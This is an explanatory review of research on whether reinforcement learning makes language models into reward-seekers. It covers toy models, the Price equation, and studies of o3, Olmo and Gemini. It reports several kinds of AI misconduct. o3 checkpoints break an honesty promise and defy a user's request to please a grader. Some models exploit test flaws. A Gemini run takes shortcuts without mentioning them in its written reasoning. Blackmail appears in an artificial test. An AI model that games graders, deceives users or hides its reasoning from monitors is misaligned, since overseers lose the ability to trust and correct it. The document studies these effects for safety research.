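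Training can also select for reward-seeking that has no initial advantage, if the model gets better at it quickly enough. For example, thinking about how an answer will be scored might lead the model to try useful strategies that it would never have tried out of habit.

The toy model depends on several assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, with nothing in between.
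- Both approaches could eventually earn the full reward.
- The model improves at an approach in proportion to how often it uses it.
- Effects from different tasks add up, and are larger between similar tasks.
- Getting better at the local skill does not make reward-seeking more effective, or the reverse.
- The model trains on all the tasks at once.

The post describes some of these assumptions as unrealistic. Relaxing them would not always shift the result in the same direction. If better local skills also made reward-seeking more effective, which seems likely, reward-seeking would dominate more easily. But a commenter pointed out that the post's model leaves out the training needed to learn an extra skill. Knowing what a grader rewards is not much use to an AI that cannot program. If reward-seeking depends on the local skill in every task, it may take less training to keep improving that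 skill than to learn reward-seeking as well.

A more serious objection, raised in another comment, is that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but has nothing to do with graders. The argument therefore supports a prediction about general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them. Checking one's work and admitting failure are also useful in many tasks, and OpenAI's experiments with health conversations suggest that rewarding such habits can spread them. Training on varied tasks may favour these habits too, if the graders reward them consistently.

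Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Fixing the computation matters because the earlier toy model trained until nothing changed, so more tasks could also mean more training. The researchers tested the framework on several models and RL set-ups, so it is better supported than the toy model.

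There is some support from the development of an actual model as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses nearly the same equation to predict how behaviours change during RL:

dL/dt ≈ 2k × a × π × (1 − π),

where L is the log-odds of a behaviour, π its share of attempts, a its advantage in reward over the alternatives, and k a constant for the training recipe. Beam's developers estimated k from a single run. They found that a behaviour's frequency before RL was informative, but that frequency could change dramatically, and that combining it with the reward advantage gave better predictions. Their comparison covered rewards aimed at particular principles, so it supports the equation for behaviour that developers deliberately reward. It is weaker evidence about a motive that nobody intended.

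### Do models learn to side with the grader?

Testing a model for reward-seeking is harder than testing a CoinRun agent. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is to satisfy the grader give the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

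They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. The second set reversed the preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style and calculated

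gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)),

where R₁ is the rate in the copy that learned that the grader preferred this style, and R₂ is the rate in the other copy. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The method needs two authorities that conflict, because when the researchers tried documents about one authority at a time, models inferred that the others would agree with it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed an invented European law because it concluded that the leadership must support it. With two opposed authorities, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks.

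Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. If later versions had only become better at learning from the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

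In a further test with a more serious conflict, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents. The last column applies the formula above.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
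| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the first set hardly changed its behaviour. The second set made it honest in nearly every case. In this test, its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that honesty earned reward. The earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

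The motive was sometimes explicit in what the models wrote. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 deliberately gave an even number. The measured gaps are better evidence than these quotations, because the researchers chose the quotations for their clarity and a model may act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

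Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. The average shift towards those preferences was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Inoculation prompting might limit this effect, but it can leave a trigger that still produces the behaviour.

These results also show why varied training may not be enough. If developers move the coin, an agent that runs right loses reward, and training corrects it. But a model that works out what each grader rewards will adjust to the change and score as well as a model with the intended aim, so training won't favour either one. If the grader makes mistakes, training favours the model that seeks reward.

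vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the approach with Olmo 3, comparing published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and did not find the trend seen in o3. Olmo 3 was trained on different data from o3 and probably had much less RL, so both results could be right. Reward-seeking may appear only after a long enough RL run, or something particular to OpenAI's tasks may have encouraged it.

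### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can also become more common without being rewarded. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, later generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that something similar happens in RL. If rewarded answers happen to have some other property more often than unrewarded ones, training makes that property more common too.

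Suppose a grader rewards correct answers regardless of flattery. Half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of those flatter the user, compared with 40% of the incorrect ones. An extreme update then moves all the probability to the correct answers without changing their relative frequencies.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, flattering | 30% | 2 | 60% |
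| Rewarded, not flattering | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| Unrewarded, flattering | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Unrewarded, not flattering | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Flattery rises from 50% to 60%, though the grader never rewarded it. The Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, gives the same result for any update:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs].

Here T is the average level of the trait, w is the number by which the update multiplies an answer's probability, and s is the answer's score for the trait, in this case 1 if it flatters and 0 if not. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers that gain probability tend to have the trait. E is the average over the model's answers before the update, and Δs is any change in the score of the same answer. A flattering answer is still flattering after the update, so Δs is 0 and only the covariance remains:

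Cov(w, s) = E[w × s] − E[w] × E[s] = 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A real update is much smaller. If it multiplied the probability of rewarded answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, flattery would rise only to 51%. Many such updates over a long training run would raise it further, but in this example it would stop at 60%, because every answer would then earn the same reward and updates would no longer favor some answers over others.

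Soubki and colleagues first checked the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. After training, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions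 were right only 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the model by the end of training.

The covariance accounted for these changes to within 0.033 on a scale where full influence is 1. But agreeing with the suggestion was an effective way to earn reward, since there were four options and a suggestion that was right half the time was twice as good as a guess. That makes it not much like a fox's floppy ears. The experiment is more like CoinRun than the flattery example, because the model learned a shortcut that worked in training and then applied it where the shortcut failed.

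The other experiment followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active during training, and those more active in wrong answers generally became less so. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving for longer. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a feature's activity on a given answer could not change. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98.

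Such a close match shows that the researchers' samples were large enough, not that they could have forecast the change. The Price equation is true by algebra, and to use it they had to know each answer's probability both before and after the update. They describe the equation as a method of accounting. In practice, it can be used to see which traits are rising, and whether selection is the reason, before a run ends. They also suggest that hitchhiking could cause emergent misalignment, but neither experiment tested this.

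### A penalty in the wrong place

If a bad trait is spreading, a developer could subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × s,

where s measures the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. This works only if s measures the trait itself, rather than some sign of it that the model can drop.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an example from one training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

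Selection could explain the result even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts and mentions it in only one. Both attempts solve the task, but the penalty lowers the reward for the one that mentions the shortcut, so training makes attempts like the other one more likely. Google's figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a reward-seeking model that worked out what the penalty applies to and stopped mentioning the shortcut.

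### When local habits may win

These theories don't imply that reward-seeking is inevitable. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that a model could in principle learn a separate list of good actions for every training task and never represent reward at all. A model that has already seen good solutions to most of its tasks may be closer to this than to the toy model's starting point, because reasoning about the grader would add little to its task-specific skills.

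Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* also describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model already uses have an advantage in RL. In the equations above, the factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for a strategy that appears in half of all attempts and 0.0099 for one that appears in 1%, so with the same advantage in reward, the common strategy gains about 25 times as fast. Developers could therefore give a model good habits before RL begins, but judging by the maze agents, bad habits from earlier stages could persist in the same way.

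Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain kinds of situations. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. For example, a model might think about graders in programming tasks, where tests are often visible, but simply try to please the user in conversation. The researchers' measurements come almost entirely from programming, so they cannot show how far the o3 versions would have sided with a grader in other settings.

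Researchers have barely tested the link between task variety and reward-seeking at the scale of leading models. The o3 study compared earlier and later points in one run, so it shows a change with more training but can't show what would have happened with fewer kinds of task. *Physics of RL* describes checking each assumption by analysing existing training runs as hopeless, because too many things vary at once. It proposes small experiments in which researchers give a model a known tendency to reason about graders, train it on different numbers of tasks, and measure how much each skill transfers.

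A theory of RL also leaves out goals that come from other stages of training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report, from work at Google DeepMind, that fine-tuning by imitation causes many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They traced two problems, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly artificial test, largely to the teacher model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not fix the problem, but having a different model write the answers did. RL may still matter indirectly, because if it made the teacher a reward-seeker, a student that learned only by imitation might inherit the tendency, even if no example mentioned a grader.
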